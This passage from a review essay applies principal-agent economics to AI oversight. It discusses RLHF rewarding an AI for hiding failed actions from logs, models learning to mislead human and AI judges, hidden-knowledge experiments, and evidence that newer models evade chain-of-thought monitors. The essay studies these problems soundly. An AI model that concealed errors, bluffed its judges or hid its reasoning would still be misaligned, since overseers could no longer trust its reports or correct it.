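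where *B*(*s*′ | *o*) is the probability she gives to *s*′ after seeing *o*, and *G*(*s*′) is what *s*′ would really be worth to her. Standard RLHF treats her choices as if they revealed *G*. If the same events always produce the same log, unlimited training favours the policy (the AI's rule for choosing actions) with the highest average *G*_obs.

This example adapts one of theirs, with different numbers. An AI can try to install a piece of software, and an attempt succeeds 40 per cent of the time. Success is worth 6, failure −5 and doing nothing 0. The log always records a success, but the AI can stop it from recording errors, so that a failed attempt leaves an empty log, as doing nothing does. A judge who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI tried and failed, so she values the log at 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5.

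| What the AI does | True value | Apparent value | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tries, with errors shown | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Tries, with errors hidden | −0.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0 |

The AI should do nothing, but the training favours trying and hiding errors. That option looks worth 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 2.1, although its true value is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × (−5) = −0.6. If the AI could not hide errors, the training would favour doing nothing, which looks slightly better than trying openly.

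The AI can learn to suppress errors without intending to deceive anyone or knowing that anyone reads the log. During training, it sometimes suppresses errors by chance. If β is 1 and the judge compares a hidden failure with a visible one, she prefers the hidden one about 99 times in 100, although both leave the computer in the same state. The scores reflect her choices, so the AI comes to suppress errors more often.

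The training has still given the AI a disposition the judge does not want. In the games with shared goals, unequal information only led to some bad results. Here it also changes what the AI tends to aim for, which supports LaCroix's view that an information problem can come first. Rauba and colleagues could reply that the harm still comes from a conflict of interest, and both claims are true in this model.

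### Two ways of looking better

The last two columns of the table use definitions from Lang and colleagues. The overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true value, or zero if it does not, averaged over everything that might happen under a policy. The underestimation error is calculated the same way, using the amount by which the true value exceeds the apparent value.

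Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two kinds of bad behaviour, each in comparison with another policy. In deceptive inflation, the judge overestimates the AI more and the AI's apparent value is higher. In overjustification, the judge underestimates the AI less, but the AI's true value is lower because it has given up something valuable to make its work look better. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

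They prove that if RLHF favours a policy that is not truly optimal, and does not favour the truly optimal one, the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the optimal policy. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, that the judge chooses according to the formula above, and that the number of comparisons is unlimited.

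The proof starts from the fact that, for any policy,

average overestimation − average underestimation = apparent value − true value.

If RLHF favours a policy over the best one, that policy has an apparent value at least as high and a lower true value, so its apparent value minus its true value must be larger. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the policy must lead to more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. In the example, moving from doing nothing to hiding errors raises the difference from −0.5 to 2.7. Of this 3.2 increase, 2.7 comes from more overestimation and 0.5 from less underestimation, so the AI shows both kinds of behaviour.

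A more suspicious judge does not solve the problem. Hiding errors still looks better to her than showing them unless she is certain that an empty log hides a failure. Suppose she also resents concealment, so she values a hidden failure at −10, and thinks that 60 per cent of empty logs hide one. She then values an empty log at −6. She values hiding errors at −1.2 and trying openly at −0.6, so the AI learns to be open, which avoids deceptive inflation. But doing nothing also leaves an empty log, so the AI learns overjustification, making an attempt that is not worth making just to show that it has nothing to hide.

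If the judge reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the AI behaved, the AI's average apparent value would equal its true value. If she knew that the AI always tries and hides its errors, for example, she would infer from an empty log that it had failed. The investor in the earlier example corrected for her adviser's known bias in the same way. But a judge who compares two logs usually does not know the policy that produced them.

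Lang and colleagues use an abstract example to show that sometimes no way of choosing between results can train an AI to do a job properly. Suppose the AI can do the job properly, fake it or leave it undone. A faked job always looks finished. A proper job usually does too, but it sometimes fails and then looks the same as a job left undone. If the judge prefers work that looks finished, faking scores highest because it never visibly fails. If she prefers work that looks unfinished, leaving the job undone scores highest.

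### Correcting for the judge's beliefs

Developers could treat a judge's feedback as a response to what she believes happened rather than what actually happened, as *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes. Suppose a robot hand is in front of a ball, and the judge approves because she thinks the hand is grasping it. The training would then record that people like the hand to grasp the ball, not that they like it to be in front of the ball.

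This can work in the installation example. Suppose the developers know that the judge thinks one empty log in ten hides a failure, and that a hidden failure is exactly as bad as a visible one. Taking a success as worth 6, they learn from her other choices that a visible failure is worth −5. If *N* is the value of doing nothing, her opinion of empty logs gives

0.9*N* + 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5,

so *N* is 0. An AI trained on the corrected values does nothing, as it should.

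If a hidden failure may have a different value *H*, the equation becomes 0.9*N* + 0.1*H* = −0.5, which has many solutions. The true values, *N* = 0 and *H* = −5, satisfy it, but so do *N* = −1 and *H* = 4. With the second pair, hiding errors would appear to be worth 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8, and the AI would learn to hide them again. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because the judge would make the same choices under either pair of values.

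Lang and colleagues turn this into a general condition. No amount of feedback can rule out a different set of values for events if those values could also come from some reward function and would give the judge the same average for everything she could observe. The feedback determines the true values, up to a constant, exactly when no such alternative exists. This condition can hold even if some logs are ambiguous. In one of their examples, the judge cannot tell whether an AI installed a second program quietly or stopped after the first. But her choices between other logs reveal the value of stopping, which is enough to work out the value of a quiet installation.

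They tested the correction with a simulated judge in four cases where standard RLHF learned the wrong behaviour. The correction led to the best behaviour in three of them, though they attributed one of these successes to luck because the feedback left the values ambiguous. In the fourth case, the AI still hid its errors.

They also prove that, when the feedback leaves no ambiguity, small mistakes about the judge's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the values. But it is hard to describe those beliefs even roughly, because different judges may believe different things after seeing the same log, and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complex computer system. Developers could also pay for some judgements based on a full view and combine them with cheaper ones, or find a way to get the AI to report the information it has.

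### An early experiment with human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training makes language models more convincing without making them more accurate. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

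For the questions, the researchers trained the model with one of two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of answers in the same task, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare AI responses. For the programs, they rewarded the model when its code passed the two simplest tests for each problem. A pilot study had found that human evaluators also tended to rely on a few simple tests.

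They then asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training, without saying which was which. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each question and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it. The last column of the table covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Training | Change in approval (percentage points) | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
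|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

People approved of more outputs after the training, although the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. The trained models invented or selected evidence more convincingly, and their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed the tests that evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct instead, it became more accurate, and its mistakes misled people far less often.

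The researchers called the effect unintended because the developers had not asked for it. They also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the models in the new study. The detector may have picked up something specific to the planted behaviour, so its failure does not show whether the new models intended to mislead.

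Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reran part of the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward models for the question-answering task never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it. The model being trained saw only the start of each passage, which was not enough to determine the answer in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The problem was milder in the programming task, where about a third of the descriptions were cut short.

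When Chandna and colleagues gave the full passage to both the general reward model and a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. With the newer model and shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result also depended on other details of the set-up. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators face it too. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper did not say this. They still consider the risk plausible, though they reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human judges.

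The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but better evidence of what training does when the reward depends on a judge that cannot check the answer. It also differs from the installation example, in which the AI knew what had happened and the judge did not. In the experiment, neither the judge nor the model being trained knew the answers to most of the questions, so the model learned to bluff rather than to hide something it knew.

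### Later experiments, and judges that are AI systems

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly found that RLHF raised a model's ratings and made its language more misleading. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80 per cent of the model's responses, a 48 per cent increase. In a marketplace test, the model used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims, and more often misled with literally true statements.

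Judges can also reward the wrong thing even when they see the whole answer. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites research in which people tended to prefer responses that agreed with them, and notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. Judges may also rate an answer before they know how it turns out. *RLHS* (2025) studies users who mispredict the results of an AI's advice, and distinguishes this from the problem Lang and colleagues describe. For example, a shopper may read every word of a recommendation and still rate it too highly because the product has not arrived yet.

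Developers increasingly use AI systems as judges because they are cheaper and faster than people. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small language models to solve school mathematics problems, with another model as the judge. The judge saw each problem and the whole solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the results for a model with half a billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) under three judges from the same family.

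| Judge's parameters | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The largest of these judges accepted a wrong answer from a slightly bigger model. The bigger model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge could see every line of the solution, so missing information doesn't explain its mistake. It either couldn't check the sum or didn't check it carefully.

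When Wang rewarded the bigger model for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points, while no AI judge produced a clear improvement. The half-billion-parameter model made no clear progress even when rewarded for correct answers, so the judges cannot be the only reason it failed to improve. However, its accuracy fell sharply only under the weaker judges.

Judges that reason before giving a score do better, but an AI can still learn to mislead them. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), small judges learned from a stronger model's ratings and reasoning, then scored other models during training. The trained models also scored very well when the stronger model judged them, but they did so with outputs that deceived it. Similar outputs deceived GPT-4.1, which had taken no part in the training. A second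 judge is therefore a poor check on the first if both have the same weaknesses.

Simple instructions can help judges a little. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested AI judges on wrong answers that came with persuasive explanations. The judges rejected 25 per cent more wrong answers when told to decide conservatively, and 13 per cent more when made to answer the question themselves first. The effects varied between judges, and one judge did slightly worse with the conservative instruction.

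Another remedy is to give the judge a second AI that argues against the first. This should help most when the judge is missing a fact, because the opponent has a reason to reveal whatever the first AI left out. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which the debaters could see a passage that the judge could not. Debate sometimes worked better than a single adviser there because it brought out evidence from the passage. The gains were smaller in work on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge was simply a weaker model.

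In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate during training, with a more capable model than Wang's. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Without an opponent, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution and received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

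With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without it and 77.3 per cent when the reward was based on the correct answer. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which probably matters more than the 2 extra points. Developers without correct answers to check against cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, so they do not know when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long arguments. In early trials its arguments became longer and longer, and it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting the critic to 150 words, though a short limit can also keep a critic from explaining a real mistake properly.

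Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI debate helps people judge claims in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Across their experiments, 507 participants judged claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as whether supersonic airliners had ever been in regular service. About half started with the wrong general belief about their topic. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, people judged 57.6 per cent of claims correctly, up from 41.3 per cent. A single AI adviser, which argued for the true claim in some sessions and the false one in others, did not improve their accuracy.

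Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that could be chance. The experiment tested only how well judges choose, and none of the debaters had trained against them. A debater rewarded for winning might learn which false arguments people find convincing, as Kenton and colleagues' critic learned that its judge favoured long arguments.

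## Whether models of human agents fit AI agents

Economists built most of the models above to describe workers, managers and sellers. People who apply them to AI disagree about how much carries over, especially about whether the losses human agents cause are a guide to those AI systems could cause.

### Are agency losses usually limited?

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, some also come to seek influence, and people gradually lose control of events. The economist Robin Hanson replied that this would be an agency failure on a vast scale, and that the large literature on agency gives no reason to expect one. In that literature, principals usually lose only a limited amount to their agents. Nor has it found that cleverer agents cause more trouble, although its models typically assume perfectly rational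 agents, which are as clever as agents can be. Hanson imagined a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers, and suspected that the child would do better with cleverer ones. He thought that anyone who expects AI to be different should produce a model that shows why.

Christiano answered that the same models assume a perfectly rational principal. A principal who cannot follow the agent's reasoning is in much the same position as one who lacks the agent's information, so he expected a gap in ability to cause similar problems. He also thought the child monarch's main problem was competition from the neighbouring kingdom, whose ruler hires clever advisers too. To keep up, the child has to leave more and more decisions to advisers and ends up with little influence.

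Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson (2020) reviewed the literature and concluded that it offers little evidence either way. After a long search and conversations with several contract theorists, they found only two papers that model a principal who reasons less well than the agent. Hanson maintained that such models exist and show no huge extra losses. If only a few exist, they are a weak basis for predicting how people will fare with much cleverer AI systems.

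Carlier and Davidson also called the models brittle, because a small change in the assumptions can greatly change the result. The drilling example supports this, since the landowner's loss depended on the driller's savings. Hanson objected that the same complaint applies to any theory in any field. That is a fair defence of economic theory, but brittleness still makes it hard to infer from human cases whether losses from AI will be small or large.

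Nearly all principal-agent models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so they exclude cases in which the agent does something she never thought of. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines such a case, in which people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans and it finds a catalyst that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. In the models, a rational principal who knows every possible action can decline to delegate, so delegation never leaves her worse off on average than doing without the agent.

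Carlier and Davidson doubted that economists would learn much by adding unforeseen actions to the models. Suppose the driller can also use explosives, and the landowner does not know this. Blasting finds water 90 per cent of the time and takes him no effort, but it ruins a field of hers worth 200. With the bonus of 25, he expects 22.5 from blasting and 10 from studying the ground, so he blasts. On average she ends up with 67.5 − 200 = −132.5 instead of 60. If the damage were only 5, she would end up with 62.5, slightly more than the original 60. The size of the loss depends on the damage figure that the modeller chose, and nothing in the model determines that figure. Hanson replied that human agents also surprise their principals, and that supply and demand is a useful model even though its conclusions follow quickly from its assumptions.

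Even an accurate estimate of the agent's rent could leave out the harm the agent does. For example, a bodyguard whose rent is not unusually high could spend his wages on a gun and shoot his employer. Most of the models also assume that somebody can enforce the contract, which might not hold if AI systems became too powerful for courts and police to restrain.

### Whether poor monitoring is enough for a rent

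Carlier and Davidson originally wrote that agents will get rents when interests diverge and monitoring is imperfect. In the comments, Wei Dai pointed to a model that meets both conditions but gives the agent no rent. He also suspected that what they called an agency rent was the reward for facing little competition. They conceded the first point and changed the text to say that AI agents *could* get some rents.

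The drilling example shows why they had to. The driller earned his rent of 10 both because nobody watched him and because he could not afford to lose anything.

But competition would not remove that rent of 10. Suppose a rival offers to work for a bonus of 20. He would gain 0.8 × 20 − 10 = 6 if he studied the ground and 8 if he did not, so the landowner turns him down, knowing he would skip the study. Competition could reduce the low-cost supplier's rent, because a buyer who found two such suppliers could make them bid against each other. Wei Dai's suspicion therefore fits some rents that come from hidden information better than it fits the rent of 10.

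An AI system that owns nothing resembles the driller without savings, if it responds to rewards at all. Carlier and Davidson thought that competition might limit the rents of AI agents because developers can copy them easily. But in the drilling example, a thousand identical rivals would all need the same bonus, so competition among them would not lower it.

### Whether an AI knows what it is doing

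In the book review *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, Nyrup (2026) accepts that people often lack information about the AI systems they use, but doubts that this makes the systems much like human agents. Human agents usually know more than the principal about their own behaviour and abilities. An AI system may have no access to such information about itself, or may be unable to use it as a person would.

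If neither the principal nor the agent knows a fact, there is no information asymmetry between them about it. Asking the agent or paying it to be honest is then useless, so the principal has to run tests instead. Economists have modeled this situation, as in Prat's example of an investment manager who does not know whether he is good at his job. Nyrup's objection also concerns only what an AI knows about itself. The AI in the File Deletion Game knew whether its code was legacy or modern, which required no self-knowledge.

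Researchers test how much AI systems know about themselves by looking for privileged access. A language model has privileged access to a fact about itself if its reports draw on something that an outside observer with the same evidence would lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains the idea with the example of a person who knows she is hungry without having to watch her own behaviour.

Some results suggest that AI models have privileged access to information about themselves. Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a different model could, even one trained on records of that behaviour. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reviews this result and another, in which a model trained on examples of insecure code could state that its code was insecure, though nobody had trained it to describe itself. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026)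 tested leading models on tasks designed to separate self-knowledge from outside inference. It found that they had privileged access to their own policies, but that success did not carry over easily from one task or model to another.

Other results are what Nyrup would expect. When Siyuan Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's answers matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. In another test, a model reported its temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, but a different model could work out the temperature just as well from the same text.

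In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined two well-known kinds of experiment. In one, a model sees examples with labels that researchers derived from its internal activity, then predicts the labels of new examples. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers that saw only the input words matched or outperformed the models. When they shuffled the data so that the labels no longer tracked the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

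In the other experiment, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic added a pattern representing a concept to Claude models' internal activity and asked whether they detected anything. They detected some of the changes and seldom reported one that hadn't happened. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they left the internal activity alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Two openly available models in which Lindsey's result had been reproduced often reported this as tampering with their internal activity. They still failed to tell the two cases apart when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer. The models may have detected only that something was unusual.

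Singh and colleagues do not rule out that models can introspect, but they set a high standard by requiring evidence that a model represents its own internal states as such. A principal needs less, because she gains from asking an AI about itself whenever its answers are better than what she could infer from outside. Binder's result meets this lower standard. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on privileged access as mixed and cites experiments by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people confidently misidentified the causes of their choices. Nyrup is right that nobody should assume an AI knows itself, but AI and human agents differ in self-knowledge by degree, and the difference varies with the question.

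### Drawing out what a model does not state

Even when an AI has information, its principal still has to extract it. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu (2021) called this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond by operating the machinery of a vault. The AI has learned to predict what the vault's cameras will show, and people choose between its plans by watching the predicted video. In one plan, a thief takes the diamond and tampers with a camera so that the picture stays the same. The AI may well keep track of the theft internally, because that helps it predict the video, but the video doesn't show the theft.

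One possible remedy is to train an extra part of the AI, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can supply correct answers only for cases they understand, and two different kinds of reporter would get all of those right. One translates what the AI has worked out into plain language, while the other gives the answer that it predicts a person watching the video would believe. They disagree only when the video fools people, so training on people's answers cannot favour the first kind over the second.

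The same difficulty arose in the installation example, where more comparisons of the same kind could not reveal what a hidden failure was worth. More careful checkers would catch some of the tampering and add those cases to the training data, but the imitator could learn to predict the careful checkers too. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many other remedies, such as favouring the simpler reporter, and described a case in which each could fail. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so their failure to find one does not mean training usually produces an imitator.

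Offering a menu of deals, the usual economic remedy for hidden information, would not separate the translator from the imitator, because they need not have any preferences. The menu spared the buyer from checking her supplier's costs only because low-cost and high-cost suppliers preferred different deals.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, studied an easier problem in which the researchers knew the right answer. They trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. For example, one model gave advice that assumed the user was a woman but, when asked directly, said it had no information about the user's gender. A smaller auditor model then tried to guess the secret using various techniques.

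When the auditor could use only direct questions and the model's replies, the most effective techniques, which relied only on the model's input and output text, raised its success rate above 90 per cent in two of the three settings. They were much less effective in the third, where the secret was a single word. Techniques that examined the model's internal activity also helped, but less, partly because a model can refuse to answer a question without using the secret.

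A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that it lacks a piece of information. However, Cywiński and colleagues told the auditor what kind of secret to look for, and they could check its guesses because they had planted the secret themselves. People who wonder whether an AI is hiding something don't know what kind of secret to look for and have no known answer to check their guesses against.

### Asymmetric understanding

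The people in the examples so far could all have understood the fact they were missing. The car owner knows what an alternator is, and the investor knows what it means to put 40 per cent of her savings into stocks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) argues that AI may create a deeper gap, in which people lack the concepts to interpret how an AI decides. Writing for a meeting of central bankers, he presents this as an adverse scenario to prepare for, but expects the benefits of AI in finance to outweigh the risks.

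His definition of understanding is relative to a question. A party understands something if no correct account of the deeper mechanism would change its answer. Formally, let *M* be the party's representation of the world and *a*(*M*, *i*) the answer it gives under an intervention *i*. The party understands if, for every correct and more detailed representation *M*′ and every intervention that the question covers,

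‖*a*(*M*, *i*) − *a*(*M*′, *i*)‖ ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest error that does not matter. Doctors began using aspirin in 1899, and nobody explained how it works until 1971. The explanation did not change how doctors prescribed it, so on this definition they already understood it well enough for that purpose.

Understanding between two parties is asymmetric if the first understands how the second will respond in the relevant situations, while the second's best picture of the first leads to systematic mistakes. Brunnermeier contrasts this with two traders who disagree about the next interest-rate decision because they have seen different data. Both know what a rise in interest rates is, so either could inform the other. He adds that a society can understand things that none of its members understands completely, if somebody understands each part and institutions give everyone else good reason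 to trust those people. He is concerned about an AI that goes beyond even this shared understanding.

Brunnermeier's main example is the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators took move 37, played by AlphaGo, for a mistake, but it helped the program win. According to Brunnermeier, understanding was asymmetric when AlphaGo played the move, but no longer was once the commentators had worked out its logic.

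The example fits his definition only loosely. It shows that AlphaGo judged the position better than the experts did, whereas the definition concerns whether AlphaGo could predict how its opponent would respond. The example also shows that asymmetric understanding need not hurt the principal. AlphaGo's developers wanted it to win, and they could check the result without understanding the move.

Brunnermeier contrasts AI agents with the agents of the standard principal-agent model in four ways.

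| | Agent in the standard model | AI agent, according to Brunnermeier |
|---|---|---|
| What is hidden | Its type or its action | Its decision rule |
| Why it departs from the principal's wishes | It gains by shirking | Its reward function is incomplete |
| What monitoring provides | Observations that the principal can interpret | Observations that she may be unable to interpret |
| Whether it can be led to report honestly | Yes, under the right terms | No, because it has no type to report |

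The difference in motives is smaller than it appears in the table. The agent in Ross's model does not shirk, because its work takes no effort. The teacher who neglected problem-solving was responding to an incomplete measure of her work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield based their account of reward functions on models of agents who respond to incomplete measures.

The claim that an AI has no type to elicit combines two ideas, that the AI has no type and that it cannot report one. A type is any private characteristic that affects what an agent does, and a hidden decision rule seems to qualify. Chen and colleagues treated an AI's goals as its type, and their principal learned about them from tests without asking the AI anything. An AI can therefore have a type it cannot describe. Brunnermeier also remarks that an AI's opacity may be strategic, which is hard to reconcile with its having nothing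 to reveal.

Brunnermeier's argument about reports is stronger. The revelation principle applies to agents that know their type and choose their best response. He points out that an AI agent's behaviour changes with its prompt, its training and the setting in which people use it, so it may have no settled type to report. He concludes that an AI's statements about itself are cheap talk. But cheap talk can be useful, as the biased adviser's two-word advice was to the investor. People can also compare an AI's statements about itself with its behaviour, as Binder and colleagues did.

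Monitoring, too, can work without an understanding of how the agent decides. The neighbour whose reports helped the landowner did not have to know why the driller chose a particular spot. But the landowner did have to know how often the neighbour would report careful work when there was none. Such error rates are hard to estimate for an AI that behaves differently when it detects a test. Brunnermeier's aspirin example is consistent with this, since people could rely on experience of the drug partly because aspirin does not adapt to the people studying it. His argument shows that monitoring may become less reliable, but not that it fails.

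### How much visible reasoning reveals

AI systems also offer a kind of evidence that human agents do not. Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer, and developers can have another AI system read this text for signs of misconduct. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

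In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) described visible reasoning as a useful but imperfect source of evidence. They said that changes in how developers build models could destroy it. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that monitors that read a model's reasoning detected misbehaviour better than monitors that saw only its actions. Longer reasoning was typically more revealing. The leading models they tested were generally monitorable, though not perfectly.

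A model's reasoning text is not a full record of how it reaches its answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints, but only a minority of their reasoning texts mentioned them.

Monitors can also miss things if a model controls what it writes. In March 2026, OpenAI gave 13 models instructions about how to write their reasoning. Each model's compliance rate was between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent, and the models often noted in their reasoning that they were failing to comply. OpenAI considered this good news, because a model that cannot control its reasoning on request may also be unable to disguise it.

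Later findings are less reassuring. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that, in AISI's tests of unreleased models, many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to a Chinese news report on these tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at keeping specified content out of their reasoning, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The researchers had told the models to leave this content out, so the result does not show how often models do the same in ordinary use.

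OpenAI's report on its own tests of Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also states that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper on monitorability that asked developers to report such changes.

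In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues looked for the causes by measuring how well models solve problems without visible reasoning and how well they control their reasoning when told to. Models got better at solving problems without visible reasoning as their perplexity fell, meaning as they got better at predicting text during the first stage of training. Some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. The March study had found that control fell with more training after the first stage, so the effect of later training probably depends on the type of training.

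Developers want better text prediction anyway, so their models may become harder to monitor without anyone intending it. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link between better prediction and harder monitoring, and urges every leading developer to publish its figures. Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect proxies, since a model that can work without writing its reasoning down may still write it down. They still expect more capable models to be harder to monitor in this way.

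*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that training on badly specified rewards makes a model's reasoning less informative. A badly specified reward can therefore give a model a goal its developers did not intend and also remove some of the evidence that would have alerted them to it.

The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning helps predict its output. The reward does not depend on a monitor's verdict, so the model does not learn to write whatever satisfies a monitor. Bakker and Anwar tested this training on three models whose reasoning had become less informative for different reasons, and monitorability improved in all three. The training also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been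 degraded. These tests concern models that still write out their reasoning, and a monitor has no such reasoning to read when a model solves a problem without visible steps.

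## Whether unequal information is a form of unequal power

A principal who can no longer follow an AI's reasoning knows less about it than she did. Whether she also has less power over it depends on what power is, a question that the economic models mostly leave aside. Sociologists and political scientists have studied it at length, and their work supports an argument that unequal information is a form of unequal power:

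1. To have power over people is to be able to bring about outcomes for them that they would reject and cannot prevent.
2. Whoever is better informed can choose among acts that the other party cannot tell apart.
3. This advantage belongs to lasting positions, such as an office or a profession, and not just to single occasions.

If all three statements are true, mechanics, officials and lawyers have power over the people they serve simply because they know more.

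### What it means to have power over someone

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one person in a social relationship can carry out his will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. *The four dimensions of power* (2020) points out that Weber's German word, *Macht*, is narrower and more coercive than the English "power". Even so, knowledge can be a basis of power under his definition, because he did not limit it to force or money.

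Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), proposed a version that researchers could measure. A has power over B, he suggested, to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would do so anyway. A policeman who sends them down a side street does. Dahl measured the amount of power as

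*M* = *p*₁ − *p*₂,

where *p*₁ is the probability that B responds in a certain way if A acts, and *p*₂ is the probability that B does the same if A does not act. Suppose a student has a 1 per cent chance of reading a book over the holidays, which rises to 99 per cent if his professor threatens to fail him. The professor's power over that choice is 0.98.

The measure works for advice as well as threats. If a car owner buys a new alternator 90 per cent of the time when a mechanic recommends one and 5 per cent of the time when the mechanic does not, the mechanic's power over the purchase is 0.85.

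Weber's definition fits the mechanic less well, because the owner agrees to the new alternator instead of resisting, though he would refuse it if he knew about the loose cable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) quotes Steven Lukes, who held that A exercises power over B by affecting B in a way contrary to B's interests. On that definition, B need not notice. The argument therefore works better if power means the ability to bring about outcomes that people would reject if they knew what was happening.

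Lukes later described power as a capacity that its holder may never use. On that view, an honest mechanic who could cheat his customers has as much power over them as one who does. An agent can therefore have power over its principal without being misaligned. In the File Deletion Game, for example, the AI could run code that the human would have refused, but it did so only when this served her goals on average.

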